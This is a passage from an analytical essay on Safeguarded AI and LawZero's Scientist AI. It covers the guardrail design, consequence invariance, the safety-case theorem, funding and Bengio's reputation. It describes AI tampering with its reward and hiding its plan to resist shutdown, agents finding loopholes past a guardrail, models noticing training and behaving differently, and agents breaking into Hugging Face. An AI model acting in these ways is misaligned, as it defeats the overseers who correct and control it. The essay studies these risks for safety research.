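When these arguments began, few specialists could write formal proofs of software, and the work took them a long time. In early 2025 Ammann reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems to 63% in a year. They have improved greatly since. In 2026 ARIA put £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

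This progress removes much of the doubt about whether producing the proofs would take too many resources. It also supports one of Dalrymple's early bets, that untrusted AI could speed up the search for a proof without affecting the proof's correctness. It helps less with the power grid. In May 2026 ARIA still thought that a direct proof of stability for a neural network controlling a grid might be out of reach, and hoped to use certificates like the danger score instead.

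Dickson's main objection also still holds. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that writing the model and the specification beforehand would be harder. A mathematician's theorem comes with complete definitions, whereas someone has to work out how to describe an electricity grid. AI can draft models too, and Ammann expected this to help a great deal, but a proof checker cannot detect that a model describes the world incorrectly. As proofs become easier to produce, people have to put more of their effort into checking assumptions. Software is the easiest place to start because its behaviour is already written down, although even there a proof usually assumes that the hardware works.

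### How much of the design was Dalrymple's

Dalrymple had described much of the plan 14 months before the thesis. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published as davidad in December 2022, describes AI assistants that draft a world model for people to review, a record of every change, a negotiated set of preferences, and a proof that the resulting system respects those preferences.

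Dalrymple's plan changed mainly in scale. In 2022 he imagined a single top-level system that would direct many smaller ones, perhaps for decades, until humanity was out of immediate danger from AI. Kolly and Segerie, who worked from conversations with him, compared the necessary world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games. Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. By 2024 he wanted separate models for different jobs, and a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field.

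He also borrowed a good deal. The name and many of the general ideas came from Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* for dividing important work among several AI systems under human guidance, instead of relying on one opaque agent. The mathematics for handling unknown probabilities drew on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory Vanessa Kosoy helped develop. Kosoy said, according to Kolly and Segerie, that only three people in the world fully understood it, so anyone taking over the 2022 version would have had very few people to ask.

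*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, is the best evidence that the central idea was not Dalrymple's alone. It has 17 authors, led by Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, and presents his programme as one of seven related research agendas. Two of the others, Christian Szegedy's from 2020 and Jeannette Wing's from 2021, predate Dalrymple's first draft. Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote that at the Bletchley Summit, the British government's 2023 conference on AI safety, they had recognised how similar their plans were. If Dalrymple had left the field that year, other well-known researchers would still have been arguing for world models, specifications and verifiers.

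However, the 17 authors agreed on only part of the gatekeeper design. They ranked verifiers from 0 to 10 and were willing to consider some weaker ones that give only an estimate, which improves with more computing. They also listed different ways to get a world model. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hoped to derive models from the laws of physics, while Bengio wanted an AI to learn many possible theories from data. Dalrymple's programme had its own features, above all the common modelling language and the plan for an agreement between rival developers, which his co-authors did not commit to building by signing the paper.

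Ammann is the clearest example of someone who had mastered the details. She helped coordinate the 2024 paper and answered its critics herself the following year, though she thanked Dalrymple for discussions that shaped her replies. In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, she gives up the hope of an early international agreement but keeps the common modelling language, describing it in places almost in Dalrymple's words.

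## How Scientist AI is meant to work, and what has been shown so far

Dalrymple relied on proof, whereas Bengio wants to build an AI that has no goals to guard against. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described such a system, called Scientist AI, without equations. A mathematical safety case followed in July 2026.

### The trouble with imitation and reward

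People have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them, so a language model that learns to continue their writing may learn to do the same. Its training text comes from a vast number of authors, and the right prompt can make it write like almost any of them, so developers can't check every character it might adopt. Bengio and colleagues also did not expect a model trained to imitate people to stay at human level, because copies of a model can exchange information far faster than people can, and each copy holds more knowledge than any single author.

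Training with rewards adds further dangers. Developers may ask for the wrong thing, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that lay at the end of each level of a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the end of the level.

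A more serious possibility is that an AI takes control of the reward itself. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but once the bear is grown, it can take the fish without doing the tricks. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable AI might work out that overwriting the number would bring a higher reward than doing its task. People would then want to switch it off, so it would have a reason to hide its plan until it could stop them. Bengio and colleagues called this scenario speculative. When they wrote, models had tampered with their rewards only in weak ways, in situations researchers had engineered.

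### A system that explains and predicts

Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It averages over all the theories according to their weights instead of using only the best one.

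Statisticians call the ideal result the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from given starting assumptions and data. No real network can calculate it exactly, because there are too many theories to consider. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it, making the system more accurate and safer, but they think more computing power makes agents more dangerous.

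LawZero describes agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning. A weather model is not goal-directed, since it does not favour sunshine over rain. Bengio and colleagues argued that a dangerous agent needs all three pillars, and that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. For extra safety, they restrict both affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI may be as intelligent as its developers can make it, but it can only output probabilities, it remembers nothing from one question to the next, and its training should give it no goals.

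The line between predictor and agent is less sharp than this suggests. A program that only rates chess moves seems to have no goal, but if someone always plays its top-rated move, the two together act as a chess player. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could similarly turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. Their design therefore can't rule out agency in the whole system, but it could keep the goals in separate code that people can read, where they would be easier to find than in a network's billions of numbers.

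### How the guardrail would block an action

LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to delete an old folder. Scientist AI considers two explanations of what the folder is. There is a 95% probability that it holds duplicates, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of destroying something the company needs. There is a 5% probability that it holds the only copies of some records, and then the chance is 60%. The overall chance of harm is

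0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.031

If the company has set the threshold at 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the deletion. The guardrail would treat ambiguous rules in the same way. It would check each action against several plausible readings of an instruction such as "do not destroy important data", and reject the action if it was too likely to violate any of them.

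Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) changed the test in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the logarithm of the odds rises by a set amount or more. Suppose that leaving the folder alone carries a 0.5% risk of harm, because a full disk might crash the servers, and that deleting it multiplies the odds of harm by about 6.4, which raises the logarithm by 1.85. If the company sets the limit at a doubling of the odds, a rise of 0.69 in the logarithm, the guardrail still blocks the deletion.

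The two tests can disagree. An action that raised the risk of a pandemic from one in a million to one in 100,000 would pass a 1% threshold but fail the newer test, because it multiplies the odds by ten. The newer test relies on doing nothing being the cautious choice, which isn't true for an AI that is flying a plane. Such situations need a separate analysis and a safe fallback, according to the safety case.

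The 2025 plan required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a cleverer agent could get around it. Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting an existing language model as a quick first version. They wanted to eventually train the system from scratch, because an adapted model might keep the human goals it picked up from its training text.

### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X is true"

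Before training, LawZero would relabel the data, because most text is unreliable evidence about the world but good evidence about what people say. It would treat measurements, computed results and proven theorems as facts, and record almost everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, it would record a page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards as a claim made by the Flat Earth Society in 2025. That record is true whether or not the claim is.

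During training, the system has to explain why each source made its claim, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. Suppose a manufacturer writes that its pump never overheats. That may be true, or the manufacturer may just want to sell pumps. Repair records and customer complaints would help the system judge which is more likely. A user could later ask whether the pump overheats, rather than what somebody would say about it.

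This partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the system might still not report everything it has worked out, but people could trust whatever it stated with high confidence. Future harm is rarely certain, so he would have the system assess statements such as "the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95", which are either true or false. If the system were unsure, the guardrail would block the action.

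When a listener asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the statements. The system's meaning of "harm" might drift away from what people mean by the word. He had arguments that this would not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested tests to detect it. The safety case also lists the system's grasp of language among its assumptions. It specifies what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished method.

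### Never rewarding the effects of an answer

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and the bank's customers read the forecast. A prediction of failure could start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers then rewarded the model for being right, they would teach it to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement called consequence invariance. Training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor for the actual or possible effects of its answers. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between two saved versions by checking which did better after release. The system is still allowed to learn to predict the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail relies on those predictions.

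The mathematical version relies on symmetry. If the starting assumptions treat two possible futures as equally likely, the training process should treat a predictor the same way after the labels of those futures are swapped. A process that rewarded predictors for bringing about one of the futures would violate this symmetry, because the swap would change which predictor got the reward.

In a small example from the safety case, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's published forecasts can change the odds of each move. Up and down are mirror images, so a predictor that respects the symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real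 world offers, which they have not analysed, and that outsiders would find it hard to verify that a system meets the requirement by watching its behaviour.

### The theorem and its conditions

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The safety case calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a limit set by its designers, compared with never answering at all. The central theorem groups all possible predictors by their training score, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior, and states that

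P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks' settings are still random. C is the most by which training multiplies that share within a group. The theorem has these conditions:

- The designers have fixed the harm, the limit on added risk and the width of the groups.
- A single finite value of C holds for every group and at every step of training.
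- Training never produces predictors that the random starting settings had no chance of producing.

Given these conditions, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The theorem holds for any finite C, but it is informative only if C × R is small. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a billion. If training multiplies it by a trillion, the upper bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

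The wider safety argument therefore needs four further premises. R must be tiny for the harm in question. Training must be consequence-invariant, which is the main reason to expect C to be small. The data and starting assumptions must not have been chosen to steer the outcome. Finally, the guardrail must be adequate even if the predictor is perfect, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check or assume this last premise for each use.

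Bengio argued that R should be tiny by comparing a harmful plan to winning at Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 good moves, a player moving at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ probability of winning. But rarity alone does not prevent training from finding a dangerous predictor. Competent predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them because the score improves as the network gets closer to competence. The argument therefore works only if nothing in the training score also leads towards dangerous predictors, even by coincidence.

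Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers would have to estimate R indirectly, because measuring it directly would mean drawing random networks until enough competent ones turned up, which would take far too long.

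### When errors share a cause

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harm requires ten dishonest answers, each understating a risk, and that the predictor gives each one with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose one training run in 100 leaves the predictor with a flaw, such as a misreading of the word "harm", that makes each of the ten dishonest answers 90% likely. In the other runs each is about 4.1% likely, so the overall probability of any one dishonest answer is still 5%. The probability of all ten is now about 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or one in 290, which is more than 30 billion times higher than if the answers were independent.

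The safety case includes a similar calculation. For a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, its guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1%, and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative and stress that the theorem does not assume independence, since R counts dangerous predictors regardless of what made them dangerous. But a single network would make all these judgements, so many of its errors would probably have common causes.

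They reply that a predictor with a distorted idea of harm would also have to handle paraphrases, contradictions and measurements consistently, and that training penalises inconsistency. This is a good reason to expect such flaws to be uncommon, but it doesn't show that they are as rare as the calculation suggests. They concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the errors that matter for safety barely affect the training score.

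### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not people using an honest predictor to do harm or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Safety is also relative to the Bayesian posterior, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a perfect predictor will miss it and still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues also leave aside attempts to trick the system with malicious questions, groups of predictors that interact, and larger systems that use a predictor to choose actions.

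LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, repeats several of these limits and concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, whose honesty is supposed to provide both. The complete system still has a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a more cautious guardrail withholds a greater number of useful answers.

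### From predictor to agent

Companies mostly want AI that does things, and a system that only answers questions can't replace it. In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin, in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he could turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the predictor would estimate how likely the action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would use these estimates to choose what to do. Bengio said that modified training could give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor, based on the same mathematics.

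This closely resembles the misuse that the 2025 plan warned about, in which someone repeatedly asks the predictor what to do and then does it, except that here there is also a safety goal. The 2025 plan had already described what could go wrong even with a safety goal. Searching for plans that are likely to succeed can have the same effect as maximising a reward, and if the user's goal is hard to reconcile with the safety goal, the search may find a plan that exploits a loophole.

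The search requires a more reliable predictor than a guardrail's ordinary work does. If the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, the guardrail will almost certainly stop a single dangerous plan that an agent proposes. But an agent that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that the predictor rates as safe, and if one of these best achieves the user's goal, the agent will choose it.

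The safety case, published three months after the interview, does not cover the agentic version. According to the safety case, training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions, but it has not yet published a proof that they are safe. The mathematics so far supports only a predictor and a guardrail.

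### Would it work in practice, and in time?

According to Wiblin, critics argue that the approach would be less sound in practice than in theory. The safety case gives this criticism some support, because its claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and several depend on assumptions about language and training that it defends informally. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods they had in mind for sampling theories had been tried only on short theories in narrow fields. They also knew of no way to guarantee that a system had found every good theory, since it might never look in the right place.

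They answer that developers can allow for errors by lowering the guardrail's threshold and having the system decline to answer when it is unsure. The theorem is also meant to cover every stage of training, including those when the predictor is still inaccurate. Bengio told Wiblin that his conditions were sufficient for safety but perhaps not all necessary. A system that missed one might therefore still be safe, but the theorem would no longer show that it was.

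Critics also say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies' models are improving very fast and cost so much to match. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. They could keep most of the techniques and data behind today's models, and he thinks the result need not cost more and might be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest heavily in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that the companies did not yet understand the method, because he had not published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had.

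The first part of that answer has been out of date since July, when the mathematics appeared. The second part is plausible, but it also suggests that companies will be slow to adopt the method even if it works. LawZero could hardly build a full-scale system alone. It had raised about $35 million by April and hoped for hundreds of millions, but a system to match the leading models would cost billions. Adapting existing models is cheaper, but it weakens the argument that the system never learned human goals.

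Bengio did not promise to finish Scientist AI in time, but he said that "it would be irrational not to give it a shot", given the stakes and the weakness of the alternatives. This is a reasonable case for funding Scientist AI alongside other work, but it doesn't show that anyone should rely on it.

### Experiments and authors

Neither the 2025 plan nor the 2026 safety case reports an experiment with a Scientist AI. LawZero has not published an error rate for a guardrail built to the design, or a comparison with an ordinary language model doing the same job. The safety case proposes tests, such as checking whether a system gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question.

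LawZero's research page describes one experiment, on existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a particular sentence, they switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked it a multiple-choice question about which sentence they had disturbed. The models found the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing labelled examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. The result is another reason to distrust today's models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work.

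Bengio is the first author of the 2025 plan and the safety case. He co-wrote but did not lead two other LawZero papers, the tampering study and a non-technical overview of Scientist AI by Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and others. LawZero credits him with conceiving the approach, but some important parts came from others. The three pillars build on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, and the account of training as the removal of inconsistencies draws on Richardson's earlier research.

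Five of Bengio's co-authors, including Richardson and Fornasiere, worked on both the plan and the safety case, so several people know the design in detail. It is less clear whether they could change it without him. He described the agentic version, the largest revision so far, as his own recent work, and LawZero has not yet had to rethink the plan because of an experimental result.

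## What Bengio's scientific standing does for Scientist AI

LawZero had raised nearly $30 million before it published a mathematical argument that Scientist AI would be safe. Its first donors could read a plan and meet about 15 researchers, but they had no results to judge. They could, however, judge Bengio's scientific record, which few living scientists surpass.

### A prize, a million citations and a chair

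In 2019, Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In October 2025 he became the first living scientist with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025).

Bengio's million citations are only a rough measure of his scientific standing. Google Scholar counts mentions in books and unreviewed papers, so other databases usually give lower totals. Machine learning is also an enormous field. Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record* (November 2025) reported that it had produced eight of the ten most cited papers of this century. About a tenth of Bengio's total comes from a 2014 paper he wrote with several others. It introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces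 fakes and another is trained to detect them. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compared that paper's 105,000 citations with the 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity, a ratio that does not reflect their relative importance. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, called Bengio's record outstanding but raw counts "crude metrics", and Bengio said that he pays as little attention as he can to his own count.

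Bengio's third and most recent distinction is that he chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned him to lead it after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and it is modelled on the United Nations' climate reports. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), he led 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD for the first edition. A second edition followed in 2026.

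Bengio's Turing Award and most of his citations are for work that made neural networks more capable. That work is relevant to Scientist AI because the safety argument depends heavily on what training does to a network, and Bengio knows as much about this as anyone. It is less relevant to whether a guardrail's threshold is adequate or whether the system's concept of harm matches ours. His role as chair of the International AI Safety Report is closer to the subject, but the report reviews evidence about AI in general, and governments did not endorse his own research by asking him to run it.

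### From reputation to money

LawZero's income has come in several steps:

| When | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Nearly US$30 million in total |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; total raised passed US$35 million |
| Early 2026 | The British-led Alignment Project | A share of £27 million for 60 projects |
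| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

Most of the first donors already funded research on AI risk. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have both done so for many years. People who know a field well can judge an unknown applicant, so Bengio's fame may have mattered less to these donors than to later ones. Tallinn and the Silicon Valley foundation may count as one donor, because LawZero later described him as giving through it.

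The Gates Foundation, better known for its work on health and poverty, gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) stressed that Scientist AI could also help with drug discovery. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero would not disclose the amount of the grant. By September 2026, LawZero also listed NVIDIA, whose chips train most of the systems Bengio warns about, as a backer.

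On 14 February 2026 the Canadian and German ministers for digital affairs signed a declaration that named LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that the funding would be up to C$300 million, for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin. *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish report by TVN24, puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The total is several times what LawZero had raised from philanthropy in its first months.

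LawZero, journalists and officials all use Bengio's scientific standing to introduce the project. LawZero's launch announcement opened with his citation rank and the Turing Award. TIME began its report of the launch with the citation rank, and so did CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* more than a year later. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* put the Turing Award in its first sentence. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero in one paragraph and identifies it by its founder's Turing Award.

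However, no donor has publicly cited his honours as a reason for giving money. In explaining the C$300 million, Solomon spoke of Canadian values and control over the country's own technology, and his colleague Mélanie Joly mentioned jobs. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, praised a "mathematically grounded approach". It also helped that Canada and Germany had been looking for joint AI projects since December 2025, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which made a safer alternative more attractive whoever proposed it.

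The order of events gives some indirect evidence. Ottawa signed its letter of intent five months before LawZero published the safety case, and also before the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither can explain the government's interest in February unless officials had seen the mathematics in draft. By then LawZero had a plan, a staff, some American money and Bengio. A minister can't check a theory about how neural networks learn, but can point to a Turing Award if the opposition asks why the money went to a nonprofit less than a year old. Bengio's standing therefore probably got LawZero considered, but it is much harder to say whether it also determined the amount.

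The British grant is a less clear case. The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, is paying LawZero to study how AI models can judge the reliability of information and separate fact from opinion, which is close to the relabelling that Scientist AI needs. An equal share of the £27 million would be £450,000. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, as the Government of Canada (2025) noted when it joined as a partner. Advisory board members don't necessarily choose grants, but the connection makes this award poor evidence of what people with no ties to Bengio think of the research. The Alignment Project may have benefited too. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, wrote that LawZero's presence added to the project's credibility.

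Bengio had access to governments before LawZero existed. Britain commissioned the safety report from him 19 months before the launch. According to his website, he also belongs to a UN scientific advisory board and has addressed the Security Council. LawZero didn't have to gain this access itself, and a new director would not automatically have it.

### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He relied largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, several of whom felt that they got too much of the credit for papers they had written with younger colleagues. Merton thought this unfair to the colleagues but sometimes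 useful to science, because researchers can't read everything and a famous name on an important paper helps it find readers.

This is hard to test with ordinary publications, because famous scientists may write better papers. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, avoided the problem by using a single paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a researcher at the start of his career. Huber's team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a finance journal. The manuscripts were identical except that some named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some no author.

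Of the reviewers who saw the laureate Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Invited researchers were also more likely to agree to review the paper when Smith's name was on it.

The experiment covered one paper in one field, and it can't show which reviewers judged the paper correctly. But it does show that specialists give considerable weight to an author's name even when they can read the whole argument. Grantmakers can hire advisers and take months to decide, which should make them less dependent on reputation than reviewers are, but many couldn't follow the safety case themselves and so have more reason to rely on it.

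Conjecture and LawZero both asked people to believe in a new kind of AI before demonstrating it. Readers complained that cognitive emulation was too vague to assess, while LawZero found large donors. Some of this difference in reception must come from the work itself, because Conjecture withheld most of its technical details, whereas Bengio and colleagues published a long paper that set out their design and many of its weaknesses. The comparison is therefore an imperfect test of the Matthew effect, which concerns equal work.

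Several of Bengio's colleagues at LawZero helped to design Scientist AI, yet newspapers and ministers call it his, although he has not hidden their part in it. When outsiders credit a researcher's work to someone else, she will find it harder to raise money on her own name later. The more LawZero gains from Bengio's fame, the less public reputation his colleagues may build, and one of them might some day need that reputation to replace him.

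### "Very confident"

In January 2026 Bengio told Sharon Goldman of Fortune that he was "now very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. Goldman reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He attributed the change to a line of thinking he had developed at LawZero, not to a single breakthrough.

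He also said he was increasingly confident that the work would take "a reasonable number of years", perhaps few enough to make a difference before the companies' systems did terrible harm. This is a much bolder claim than the first, because a method can be possible in principle and still arrive too late or cost more than anybody will pay.

When the interview appeared, the mathematics was still six months from publication, so a reader could not examine the main reason for his confidence. What could such a reader reasonably infer? An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the method can work. Suppose also that Bengio would sound this confident in 80% of cases if it could work, and in 40% of cases if it couldn't, because people who start organisations tend to believe in their plans. After hearing him, she should put the chance at

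(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

If he would be wrongly confident in only 10% of cases, the answer rises to 0.67. The answer depends on how readily he would believe in a method that fails, and we can't learn that from his prize or his citation count.

Bengio's history offers some evidence that his opinions respond to reasons. He began in despair and became confident only after working on the problem, so his confidence tells us more than that of someone who is always hopeful. He had also turned publicly against the direction of his own field, which must have been uncomfortable.

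But Bengio was also speaking as the head of a young organisation seeking money, on the day it announced its board. In the same interview he accused the AI companies of "motivated cognition", the habit of avoiding thoughts that threaten one's self-image, and said he had once done the same about his own research. Later that year he told CBS News that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. He could overlook a flaw in Scientist AI in the same way that he overlooked the dangers of deep learning while building his career on it.

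Bengio's belief that the assumptions of the safety case hold is no substitute for testing them or for completing the unfinished parts of the method.

Readers have been able to study the argument itself since July 2026, and those who can follow it should now give Bengio's confidence much less weight, because his confidence comes from that argument. If they find it convincing and then become even more certain because Bengio believes it, they are largely counting the same evidence twice. His opinion still has some independent value where he knows things that are not in the paper, such as how similar networks have behaved in training or which objections he has already tried and rejected.

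Anyone who had relied on Bengio's statement about timing in January would have had to reconsider it before the end of the year. In the CBS News interview, Bengio said he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had thought before the Hugging Face break-in. LawZero had therefore turned to shorter-term goals, above all showing that another way of training would not produce systems that cheat and hide it. He did not withdraw his claim that AI without hidden goals is possible.

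### Should people defer to him?

Most people have to rely on experts for technical questions, and there are good reasons to rely on Bengio. He has worked on neural networks for more than three decades, and was right about their promise when many of his colleagues were not. His views on how these networks learn deserve more trust than those of a journalist, a minister or most people who write about AI risk. He also has a good deal of reputation to lose if he promotes a method that turns out to be worthless. A donor who read the safety case as though its author were anonymous would be ignoring relevant information.

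A rule such as "trust the winners of the Turing Award" gives no clear answer, because the winners disagree. LeCun shared the prize with Bengio and Hinton for the same body of work, but he doesn't think that today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in November 2025 that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disparaged their fear. Bengio and Hinton outnumber him, but three people who built their careers on closely related ideas are a very small sample.

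LeCun's disagreement also bears on a different question from the one Bengio answered in January. If LeCun is right, the world may not need Scientist AI very urgently, but the method could still work. Similarly, Hinton's agreement about the danger doesn't mean he expects this plan to remove it. Researchers who take the danger seriously and have spent years looking for solutions are best placed to judge the plan, and Bengio admitted to Goldman that his optimism is not common among them. That should worry a prospective donor more than LeCun's opinion, because these researchers have good reason to want a solution.

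It doesn't refute him either. New ideas usually start with few supporters, and in January his critics had not seen the mathematics. A donor without technical training would probably do best to treat Bengio's standing as a reason to pay for a serious examination of the plan, and to choose examiners who don't work for him. A government planning to let Scientist AI guard a power station would need far more than his standing. Wrongly funding some research wastes money, but a guardrail that people wrongly trust could let through the harm it was meant to stop.

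### Standing on loan to Safeguarded AI

Bengio's reputation has also helped someone else's programme. He became Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI on 7 August 2024, ten months before he launched LawZero. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) opened with his Turing Award and described his duties only in the last paragraph. He was to advise on the whole programme, particularly its machine-learning and applications areas, while Dalrymple remained in charge.

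The appointment had a scientific reason, as the two men had co-authored a paper on guaranteed safe AI that May. ARIA was already paying for the programme and had opened its first calls for research teams, so Bengio's standing did not secure the £59 million. At most it could help to attract attention and applicants, and the announcement promoted the call for applications then open.

Bengio no longer seems to hold the post. An older version of ARIA's programme page named him as Scientific Director, but ARIA's 2026 team lists leave him out, although they include Dalrymple as an adviser. Bengio's current biography mentions LawZero, Mila and the safety report but no role at ARIA. ARIA does not appear to have announced his departure, so it is unclear when or why he left.

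The work Bengio was meant to concentrate on has changed completely. ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning area in November 2025 and later cancelled the second round of its original applications plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described how he, Ammann and two ARIA executives reached the November decision, without mentioning Bengio. The programme kept its £59 million budget and went on to fund new projects with no Turing laureate on its team page. Bengio's standing was useful to Safeguarded AI, but the programme did not depend on it because it had public money.

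### What the other founders' credentials could buy

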